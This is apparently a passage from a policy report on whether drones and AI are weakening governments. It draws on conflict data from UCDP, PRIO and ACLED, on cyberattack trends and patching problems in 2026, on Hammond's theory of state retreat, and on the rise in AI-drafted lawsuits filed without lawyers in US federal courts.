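His evidence that terrorists adopt technology quickly is mixed. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, and its supporters took about three more years to embrace it. He says terrorists adopt technology more slowly than American students but faster than large government bureaucracies. He wrote most of the article in late 2024, and he predicts attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons "within the next few years" without citing any past ones. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that deaths from terrorism had fallen to their lowest level since 2008.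 The spread of drones and open models has therefore not yet produced a general rise in terrorist killing, though his forecast could still prove correct.

### Governments with drones of their own

Governments have bought drones too, and in much of Africa they had them before armed groups did. Dass reports that at least 31 African countries have acquired drones, with Turkey as the largest supplier, and that nine have started to produce their own. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Dass that government drones had seriously disrupted armed groups in Mali and elsewhere, and that this may have led the groups to adopt drones themselves.

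In Sudan, the army and its main opponent, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), both have powerful suppliers. The RSF is a paramilitary organisation that served the government before the war began in 2023. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's finding that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology, while networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the RSF through neighbouring countries. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, seven times as many as the year before. The number of attacks rose by only 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people.

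Even with drones, the army could not hold its position in Darfur, where the RSF took the city of El Fasher in October 2025. By August 2026, however, ACLED's analysts were describing army gains, pressure on the RSF and intensifying drone warfare. The war shows that a government can keep up with its rivals if foreign states will sell it weapons. It is weak evidence of what small groups can do on their own, because the RSF is a large force with foreign backing.

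Drone strikes caused nearly 75% of the civilian deaths that UN human rights monitors documented in Sudan, Arete News' *Nearly 75% of documented civilian deaths in Sudan are drone strikes* (2026) reported in November. Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026) gives the period as the first ten months of the year. The strikes have also spread beyond the front lines. Monitors cannot document every death, and a drone strike on a town may be easier to confirm than killings in a remote village.

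Myanmar's junta also learned from its opponents. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that four years after the coup the junta had adopted drone technology as part of a heavier air campaign, and that it advanced in Mandalay Region and Shan State. The army has thus recovered ground even though the
rebels' drone use is exceptionally high. Drones are only one possible reason for the army's gains. The junta began conscripting soldiers in 2024, and China pressed some of the rebel armies near its border to stop fighting.

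Governments that buy attack drones still need separate defences to protect their barracks from drone attacks. Fishman recommends electronic countermeasures and simple physical barriers for likely targets, and the Institute for Economics & Peace describes interceptor drones and microwave weapons that disable several drones at once. But shooting down a drone often costs much more than the drone itself. Dass found in October 2025 that African forces still lacked the defences they needed. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, judged that easier access to drones had given non-state groups an advantage and that African governments would need several layers of defence. Latin American governments have now faced enough of these attacks that Ziemer (2026), in *What Latin America Can Teach the United States about Drone Defense*, sees them as partners Washington could learn from.

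### More conflicts, but not mainly smaller ones

If the fragmentation hypothesis is right and small groups are gaining power relative to governments, the number of conflicts should be rising and their typical size falling. Fighting between non-state groups should also make up a growing share of the total, as governments lose the power to suppress it. The best long data series for checking this comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, whose records of state-based conflicts go back to 1946.

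The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the highest number in its series, according to its June 2026 release. Thirteen were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. This was the most wars since 1992. The table compares 2025 with 2024. The 2024 figures for state-based conflicts and wars are given as first published in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025). The count of non-state conflicts comes from *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), an annual overview of Uppsala's data by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

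| Measure | If conflict were fragmenting | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based conflicts | More | 61 | 65 |
| Conflicts between two or more states | No clear prediction | 4 | 8 |
| Share of state-based conflicts that were wars | Lower | 18% | 20% |
| Non-state conflicts | More | 79 | 75 |

The number of state-based conflicts rose from 59 in 2023 to 65 in 2025, as predicted, but conflicts between governments account for the whole net increase. There were two of these in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025. The eight include Russia against Ukraine, Iran against Israel, and India against Pakistan, all between governments with large armies.

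The evidence on the size of conflicts is mixed. In 2025, 52 of the 65 state-based conflicts stayed below 1,000 battle deaths, but most conflicts were already this small in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of these minor conflicts rose only from 50 to 52, while the number of wars rose from 9 to 13. However, the average number of battle deaths per state-based conflict fell slightly, from more than 2,500 in 2024 to about 2,350 in 2025, when the total was about 153,000.

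That average is a poor guide to the typical conflict because one war raises it so much. At least 94,700 people died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, about 62% of all deaths in state-based fighting. The other 64 conflicts averaged roughly 900 deaths each. Cheap drones are more prominent in Ukraine than almost anywhere else, and the war there has been a long war of attrition between two states.

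The prediction about non-state conflict fits the data least well. Fighting between groups such as Mexican drug cartels killed about 14,500 people in 2025, the fewest since 2013, and Rustad describes a downward trend since 2020. The death toll is still well above what was normal before 2013. Rustad attributes part of the latest decline to fewer killings between Mexican cartels, which had drones throughout the period.

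A rebellion against a government counts as state-based conflict, so non-state conflict can fall without non-state groups becoming weak. In 57 of the 65 state-based conflicts, a government was fighting at least one armed group. Two of Rustad's other findings fit the fragmentation hypothesis better. Of the 35 countries with a state-based conflict, 19 had more than one, and Myanmar had five civil conflicts at the same time. A record 55 governments and groups carried out deliberate mass killings of civilians, which Uppsala calls one-sided violence.

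### How the counting rules affect the result

Uppsala's conflict count can miss fragmentation within a civil war. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* by Pettersson (2026) defines a state-based conflict by what the parties say they are fighting over, either control of the government or control of a territory. A country can have several civil conflicts over different territories, but only one over its government. If a rebel army fighting for control of the government splits into ten independent armies with the same aim, Uppsala still counts one conflict.

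Fragmentation can even keep a conflict out of the data, because a conflict is recorded only if at least one pair of opponents causes 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. Pettersson gives the example of two rebel groups whose separate clashes with a government each cause 20 deaths. Neither pair reaches the threshold, so no conflict is recorded despite the 40 deaths. Thirty deaths between November and February might also go uncounted because they fall in two calendar years, although the same number between June and September would count.

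The rules have the opposite effect for fighting that involves no government. The *UCDP Non-state Conflict Codebook* by Pettersson (2026) counts each pair of opposing groups as a separate conflict. Ten militias that all fought one another could produce 45 conflicts, as long as the fighting between each pair caused at least 25 deaths. A fall from 79 non-state conflicts to 75 therefore does not indicate hidden fragmentation of this kind, although many of these conflicts cause close to 25 deaths and their number varies from year to year.

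Some violence falls outside both categories. A lone attacker with an autonomous drone is neither a government nor an organised group, so he could kill many people without adding to either count. Testing Fishman's forecast will require records of terrorism and crime as well as war.

Small conflicts are also the easiest to miss. *The underreported death toll of wars* uses a statistical model and a survey of the people who code Uppsala's data to try to correct the programme's tendency to underestimate deaths. A few missed deaths can keep a village conflict below the 25-death threshold, though they would not change how the war in Ukraine is classified. If journalists leave an area as its government loses control, fragmentation there could go unrecorded as it worsens.

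### Why the totals disagree

Uppsala estimates that organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. This total includes deaths in fighting and about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, most of them in Sudan. PRIO's press release gives 245,000 but describes all of them as deaths in "battle-related violence", and Rustad's summary uses a similar phrase. That label doesn't fit the El Fasher massacre, where most of those killed were civilians murdered outside battle.

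It also obscures what changed. PRIO reports that the total rose by about 57,000, from 188,000 in 2024. Rustad reports that deaths from one-sided violence rose by more than 62,000, from 14,200 to 76,500. Deaths in fighting must therefore have fallen slightly, from about 174,000 to 168,000. The overall increase came from massacres, above all in one city, and these figures do not connect the massacres to a new technology.

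PRIO's page for Rustad's paper gives a third total, "more than 255,000", which is probably a mistake, since the published parts add up to about 244,000. Uppsala's and PRIO's rankings of 2025 are consistent. Uppsala calls it the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and PRIO calls it the third deadliest since the Cold War. According to the German broadcaster DW, PRIO places it behind 1994 and 2021.

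The high rank of 2021 shows how much the data can change. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) reported 120,000 deaths for 2021 and 237,000 for 2022. A year later, *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) raised the 2022 figure to 310,000. For PRIO's ranking to be right, Uppsala must since have more than doubled its estimate for 2021 and lowered the one for 2022. The likely reason is new information about the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Uppsala must also have reduced the 61 conflicts it first reported for 2024, because Rustad describes 65 as six more than in any earlier year.

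*Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), differs on the direction of change, estimating that deaths fell by 4.2%, from 249,000 in 2024 to 238,000 in 2025. It counts six armed conflicts between states instead of eight, but also finds that their number doubled. Conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths rose from four to five, while those with 1,000 to 9,999 fell from 23 to 20. The growth in conflict between states is therefore a firmer finding than any one-year change in total deaths.

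### The government share of violence

ACLED counts violent events, such as clashes and air strikes, while Uppsala counts conflicts. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 events in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2021. Government forces took part in 74% of them, the highest share since ACLED's coverage became global six years earlier. This share should have been falling if armed groups were displacing governments as the main users of force.

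The war in Ukraine probably accounts for much of the record. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) lists 1,958 conflict events for one week in July 2026. At that rate, a year would have about 100,000 events, more than half of the 2025 world total. Government forces take part in nearly all of the war's events. If 2025 was similar, the government share in the rest of the world would be around 45%. This rough calculation combines figures from two different years, but it shows that the 74% cannot be typical of countries at war.

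ACLED also attributes a growing share of violence against civilians to state forces, 35% in 2025 compared with 20% in 2020. Non-state groups and mobs were still responsible for about two-thirds of it in 2025. None of these percentages measures state capacity. A government that bombs its own provinces takes part in many violent events, but it may be bombing them because its officials can no longer work there.

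### AI as a possible cause

The number of conflicts began rising too early for today's AI to explain the increase. The Institute for Economics & Peace finds that the number of state-based conflicts doubled in the 15 years to 2024, and attributes almost all of the growth to civil wars in which foreign troops take part. These have increased by more than 175% since 2010. The number of countries with some involvement in a conflict abroad rose from 59 in 2008 to 103, and most of them were helping a government against rebels or terrorists. Uppsala University noted in 2025 that states had also become more likely to support armed groups in other countries.

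Wars have also become harder to end. The institute reports that the share of state-based conflicts ending in a peace agreement fell from 23% in the 1970s to about 4% in the 2010s, while the share ending in a clear victory fell from 49% to 9%. When old wars continue, the number under way grows even if new ones start no more often, as in Fearon and Laitin's data. Drones might now be prolonging some wars by making it difficult for either side to advance, but peace agreements and clear victories had already become rarer before then.

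The published totals do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not, so Colombia's 149 or 333 attacks may include some by drones with some automatic guidance. To find an effect of AI, researchers would have to record which weapons used it and then compare similar places with and without them, as Shapiro and Weidmann did for mobile phones in Iraq. They would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of foreign aid, because the groups with the best software may be the ones with the richest patrons.

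The lack of a visible effect is equally weak evidence that AI will never have one. Even the 2025 figures come from a year when most armed groups with drones were still learning to use ordinary ones, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

Data for the second half of 2026 are still fragmentary. The Uppsala figures for 2026 that Our World in Data has processed stop at the end of June. They come from quarterly reports, which are less certain than the annual data and often too low, but they already add Benin, on the southern edge of the Sahel, to the countries taking part in a civil conflict. The later reports from Sudan, Mali and Ukraine describe heavy drone use by governments and their opponents but do not count conflicts. Uppsala published each of its last two annual totals in June, so a full count for 2026 is unlikely before mid-2027.

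## Cyberattacks and the organisations least able to defend themselves

A cyberattack can close a hospital laboratory or erase a ministry's files without killing anyone in battle, so conflict data such as Uppsala's leave out nearly all cyberattacks. These attacks can still weaken a government, because an office that cannot open its own records cannot collect taxes or pay pensions. Like cheap drones, AI lets small groups carry out attacks that used to take more money and skill, but their targets can use AI too. Which side gains more depends on how hard each searches for software flaws and how quickly the target repairs them.

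### When more effort helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

Military writers often express the offence-defence balance, the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of defence, as a fixed ratio. If it takes $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio would stay the same if both sides spent ten times as much. In their example, an army can march round a wall that covers half a border, so the money spent completing the wall buys far more protection than the money spent on the first half.

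They find a similar pattern in the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the developer and the users do not yet know about. In their model, attackers and defenders search the same software independently and at random. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. Suppose the software has N flaws, the attacker makes an effort of A and the defender an effort of D, with neither effort greater than N. The attacker then ends up, on average, with this many flaws that the defender has missed:

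A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and each side makes an effort of 5, the attacker finds five flaws. The defender has missed half of those, or 2.5. The table gives the results for other levels of effort.

| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws if the defender matches it | Usable flaws if the defender's effort stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |

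If both sides work equally hard, attackers do best when each side has found half the flaws. After that, the defender starts to run out of flaws to find, and at 10 the attacker has none left to use. But a defender that never increases its effort becomes more vulnerable every time the attacker's tools improve.

In Gennaioli and Voth's model, a technology that helps both sides equally leaves their chances unchanged, but in cyberattacks it can help either attackers or defenders. Raising both sides' efforts from 1 to 5 helps attackers, while raising them from 5 to 10 removes the attackers' advantage. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the world's software, so it is hard to say which of these changes AI is now producing.

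Two assumptions in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model matter a great deal for AI. The first is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use the same AI model, they may well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. The second is that the stock of flaws is fixed. Real software changes constantly, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

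*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a more recent model that allows the opposite order, in which the defender starts with an advantage and loses some of it as its own spending grows. This can happen because the attacker's AI is useful partly for eroding the defender's AI, so a defender that spends more also gives the attacker more to erode. Both results come from idealised theory, and they differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders can eventually find and fix every vulnerability.

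### From a flaw found to a fix installed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw is closed once a defender finds it. In practice, a programmer still has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than installing fixes.

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Attackers may exploit more of this year's flaws later.

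Large projects can write fixes very quickly. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Elsewhere a backlog has built up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those may be recent reports, or repairs not yet entered in the ledger, so the true share could be higher.

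Installing security updates often takes even longer. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, thinks that within 18 months AI could repair much of the software now in use by rewriting it, but that organisations could not put the new versions into service that fast.

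A small change to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much installing fixes matters. Suppose the defender searches as hard as the attacker but installs only half of its fixes. If each side finds 1, 5, 9 or 10 of ten flaws, the attacker is left with an average of 0.95, 3.75, 4.95 or 5 usable flaws. The turning point disappears, and more effort on both sides always helps the attacker. The same is true if the defender installs fewer than half of its fixes.

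A published fix can increase the danger for organisations that delay installing it, because attackers can learn about the flaw from it. Microsoft released a fix about two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, and computers that had it were immune. The attack still reached hundreds of thousands of machines and caused losses of more than $4 billion. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time attackers need after a flaw becomes public. As a hypothetical example, if that time fell from 30 days to two, an organisation that installs fixes on the first day would remain safe, while one that takes 14 days would go from being safe to being exposed for 12 days.

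### Small firms, hospitals and poorer governments

Murphy and Stone describe organisations as "trailing-edge" when they have old software and few security staff and are slow to install updates. In the British survey, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and 19% had given staff security training in the past year.

Neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble for a small firm, because badly protected firms far outnumbered the skilled criminals who could attack them. Suppose an attack on a dental practice would bring in $500 on average but take $2,000 worth of a criminal's time, so nobody attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes worthwhile even though nothing about the practice has changed. Murphy and Stone also expect punishment to deter fewer attackers, because investigators often identify hackers by their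 working habits and AI agents leave fewer such traces. This would weaken the state's coercive capacity as well as the firm's defences.

Hospitals have never been able to rely on obscurity for protection. According to the trade publication HSToday's account of an NCSC report, criminals look for victims who are likely to pay a ransom, cannot stop working and hold sensitive data. Hospitals meet all three conditions. An attack on Synnovis, a British healthcare provider, led to £32.7 million in costs and at least one patient's death. Hospitals may also depend on equipment whose software nobody can safely update. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* said that every organisation has systems it cannot patch and would have to design its networks around them.

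Poorer governments probably find it hardest to defend against cyberattacks. A ministry with two technicians may have to choose between installing security updates and keeping the payroll running. If an attack disables part of the electricity network, a country with few specialist engineers will take longer to restore power. Such a government can copy defensive software from a richer one at little cost, but it still needs its own trained staff and procedures to use it.

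Money alone does not solve the problem. The American credit agency Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits when it was breached in 2017. Its staff began installing an important fix almost as soon as the developer announced the flaw, but they missed one old system. Attackers entered two months later, and Equifax took another eleven weeks or so to notice. They took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how the company managed updates and had recommended, among other things, an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax set deadlines for the improvements but did not carry them out in time. Murphy and Stone blame divided responsibility and poor communication as well as a shortage of staff.

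### The attacks of autumn 2026

Up to late September, software makers had issued record numbers of fixes, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated tools designed for security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

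Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of new flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using old weaknesses. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers use were new, and that AI mainly made the work faster, cheaper and more thorough. The increase in newly discovered flaws may therefore have contributed little to this first rise in attacks, and its effect may be still to come.

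Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate, if not more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many. Several customers of a shared supplier could also report the same attack, so attacks may have risen less than reports.

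On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted organisations around the world since at least October. The targets included government and law enforcement, Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there had been, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

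The warning centred on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool released in July that attackers were misusing within weeks. The code-hosting site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but a later count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after that date. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and professional testers. Even so, the count suggests that removing an open tool from its original site does little to limit its use once people have copies, which is also true of open-weight models.

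All of these figures come from rich countries whose authorities collect reports. A government without a working cybersecurity agency may suffer a similar increase that nobody counts, just as Uppsala can miss small conflicts in places that journalists have left. The figures are good evidence that attacks increased in several countries, but they do not measure how much of the increase AI caused.

### Hurried repairs and the November outages

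Delaying a security fix can be dangerous, but so can installing it immediately, because a faulty fix can stop a system as completely as an attack can. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, used this risk to explain why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon quoted the researcher Halvar Flake's saying that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker's software can try something, fail and try again, and it is usually clear when it has succeeded. Defenders work on systems that the organisation needs every day, often without a clear sign that an action has helped, so someone has to weigh each risky change and take responsibility for it.

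One of the outages of November 2026 may have resulted from a repair that went wrong. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruptions to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

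The connection with AI is indirect and rests mainly on the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That explanation does not show that hurried patching caused the other outages, but it makes the danger Chismon described in September more plausible, because few organisations have more technical skill than the NSA.

The risk of a faulty update also grows with the number of updates installed. If, for illustration, each update independently had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, an organisation that installed 50 a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one such failure that year, and one that installed 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. A large bank can reduce this risk by trying each update on a copy of its systems first. A town council or small clinic may have no such copy, so it has to accept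 either the risk of waiting or the risk of breaking something.

### AI agents as security staff

The recent attacks were ordinary, which is one reason to think defenders can cope. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The automated tools also generate so much activity that defenders can easily detect them, although later versions may be quieter. The NCSC can assess only the attacks it knows about, so its judgement may not account for stealthier ones. But if that judgement is broadly right, most organisations need somebody to do the routine security work they have neglected, rather than a technical breakthrough.

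AI agents could do much of that work. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time employees, which a small hospital may be unable to afford. An agent could watch for unusual activity through the night, keep a list of every system and check which ones have missed an update. At Equifax, a complete and current list might have revealed the forgotten system before the attackers found it. Small organisations can also rent software from large companies that install the updates for them, though they then depend on those companies.

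Deciding how much authority to give an agent is harder. Chismon thinks organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defence and recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats. The FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Both positions are compatible with the NCSC's suggestion to judge an automated action partly by how far its effects reach and whether staff can reverse it. Staff can easily reconnect one laptop in the morning, but they could not easily undo an overnight change to a hospital's entire network. An agent with permission to make such changes would also be a valuable target for attackers.

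*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) offers theoretical support for spending on quick repair as well as on the search for flaws. In its model, a defender can pay to find weaknesses in advance, to end break-ins sooner, or both. In one example, deterring the attacker costs 3.40 units if the defender can improve only its search, but 2.58 if it can also speed up its response, a saving of about a quarter. When attacks are cheapest for the attacker, the best plan puts all the extra money into response. For a small organisation, this favours reliable backups and a practised recovery plan over trying to find every flaw.

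The British government is also developing Cyber Shield, a shared defence that would use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. A shared service could help local councils that cannot hire their own specialists, but Chismon says that making autonomous repairs safe is an unsolved research problem.

### General fragility or a wider gap

The evidence from autumn 2026 points more towards a widening gap between organisations than towards AI making all of them fragile, because the attackers were using familiar weaknesses that well-run organisations had the means to close. If every organisation were becoming fragile, break-ins should also be rising among those that install fixes promptly. The NCSC had expected something like this gap. Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* describes an earlier assessment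 that warned of a growing "digital divide" between organisations with the resources to defend themselves and those without.

No published study has yet compared the change in break-in rates between organisations that patch quickly and those that patch slowly, matched for size and value to criminals, which would settle the matter. National totals mix the two groups. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim should be to help defenders in either case. An average across all organisations would also hide the difference that matters most for the weakening hypothesis, because a national tax authority could become safer while town councils in the same country became easier to attack.

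Weak security in one organisation may also harm the people and better-defended organisations that depend on it. A well-run hospital can lose access to blood tests if an attack stops an outside laboratory, and most of the people whose records were stolen from Equifax had no say in how it managed its servers. Central governments rely on local offices for registers of births, land and voters. If attackers can compromise enough of these weaker organisations, good security in central government will not keep public services running.

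## Overloaded agencies and shrinking tax revenue

If AI lets people write a lawsuit, an objection or a records request in minutes, public offices may receive more than they can process, even if every filing is lawful. If AI also moves income from wages to profits, the government may have less tax revenue to pay the officials who process them. Samuel Hammond combined these two ideas in a 2023 account of how government might retreat.

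### Hammond's account of government retreat

In the second essay FAI republished, Hammond applies economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to the state. A company hires its own staff when outside contractors are too expensive to find, bargain with and monitor. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. People could in principle negotiate with every factory that pollutes their air, but taxing the factories costs less. If AI makes searching, bargaining and monitoring much cheaper, other bodies could take over some of what governments do.

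Easier monitoring has also made governments larger. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could supervise distant officials more easily, and the bureaucracy grew. Hammond accepts that AI could have the same effect, so his argument also depends on private bodies adopting AI faster than governments.

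This is partly because agencies are slow and partly because of legal limits. Suppose AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector. The US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so the accused could refuse the test. But an employer could secretly analyse a worker's face, and the law against lie-detector tests at work would be very hard to enforce. Hammond concludes that AI will bring a "net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

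The third FAI essay describes what happens if the US government hardly changes. Agencies cannot keep track of a fast-growing economy, and some receive so many automated requests that they stop working properly. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, while tax software makes its clients' finances too complicated to audit. People then turn to private arbitration, private product-safety ratings, private schools and neighbourhood surveillance. Hammond thinks they will accept this because they already let casinos and employers monitor them in ways they might not tolerate from a government. The government ends up with a few core tasks and many contracts.

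Hammond calls this the default scenario, but he expects countries with high public trust and strong ministries to reform in time. Each step also need not lead to the next. For example, an overloaded court can charge fees or use AI itself, and a legislature can regulate the private substitutes.

### The New York taxi example

Hammond uses ride-hailing as a small-scale model of the whole process. By his rough figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Uber and Lyft connected riders and drivers directly and used ratings and tracking to do much of what licensing had done. Hammond says this moved the market's governance from a public commission to competing private platforms.

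The example shows how quickly people can abandon a regulated service once transaction costs fall, even when the old providers resist, but it is weaker evidence that the city lost control. Taxis were already private businesses, and the New York commission still licenses the drivers and vehicles that the apps use. In 2018 the city capped the number of new ride-hailing vehicles, then set minimum pay for drivers. The platforms' detailed records may have made regulation easier, because logged trips are simpler to count and tax than cash fares.

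A falling share can also exaggerate how much business the old service lost. Suppose total trips rose from 100 to 200 while the taxis' share fell from 90% to 10%. Taxis would lose 70 trips and the apps would gain 170, so most of the apps' growth would come from new trips rather than from taxis.

Taxi rides are also unusually easy to remove from government control, because the passenger pays for the ride and can tell whether it was good. Courts and tax offices, however, often deal with people who would prefer not to take part. A landlord and tenant can choose a private arbitrator, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner still needs a court.

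### Lawsuits without lawyers in the United States

The best evidence on overloaded agencies comes from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, while the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that count starts with the fiscal year in October, the full-year total would be roughly 44,000 to 50,000.

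Shah and Levy use a simple model to predict where AI should matter most. A person hires a lawyer if the lawyer is worth more to her than the price, p. AI can do part of the lawyer's work, which reduces the lawyer's value to her by an amount a. The share of cases without a lawyer then rises by about

a × f(p)

where f(p) measures how many litigants were close to the point of indifference. If AI replaces $500 worth of a lawyer's work, and 1% of litigants fall within each $100 just above the price, the share rises by five percentage points. The increase should therefore be largest in types of case where many people already managed without a lawyer.

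That is roughly what happened. Self-representation rose sharply in "simple" categories such as civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination, and hardly at all in complex ones such as patents. According to a law firm's count in Strom (2026), *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, self-represented employment suits grew by 49% in 2025. The rise was almost nationwide, with the 2025 total higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022 in all but six states.

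None of this proves that AI caused the increase, as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He suggests that rising consumer debt may also have driven people to court. Debt probably contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the share of self-represented litigants barely moved during the recession that began in 2007. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards.

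The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a sample of complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson, using a different method on two large categories of case, attributes a net 13.9% of freely drafted complaints to AI. That share seems too small to explain the whole surge, because the average number of suits from self-represented plaintiffs rose by 55%, which means about 35% of the later suits were additional. But these measures may understate AI's role, since detectors can miss text that people have rewritten, and a plaintiff may ask a chatbot for advice before filling in the court's form by hand.

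More access to court has not helped self-represented plaintiffs win more often. They already lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others, and that AI drafting did not improve win rates. AI may be writing worse complaints, or it may be helping people pursue weak claims that they would not have bothered with before.

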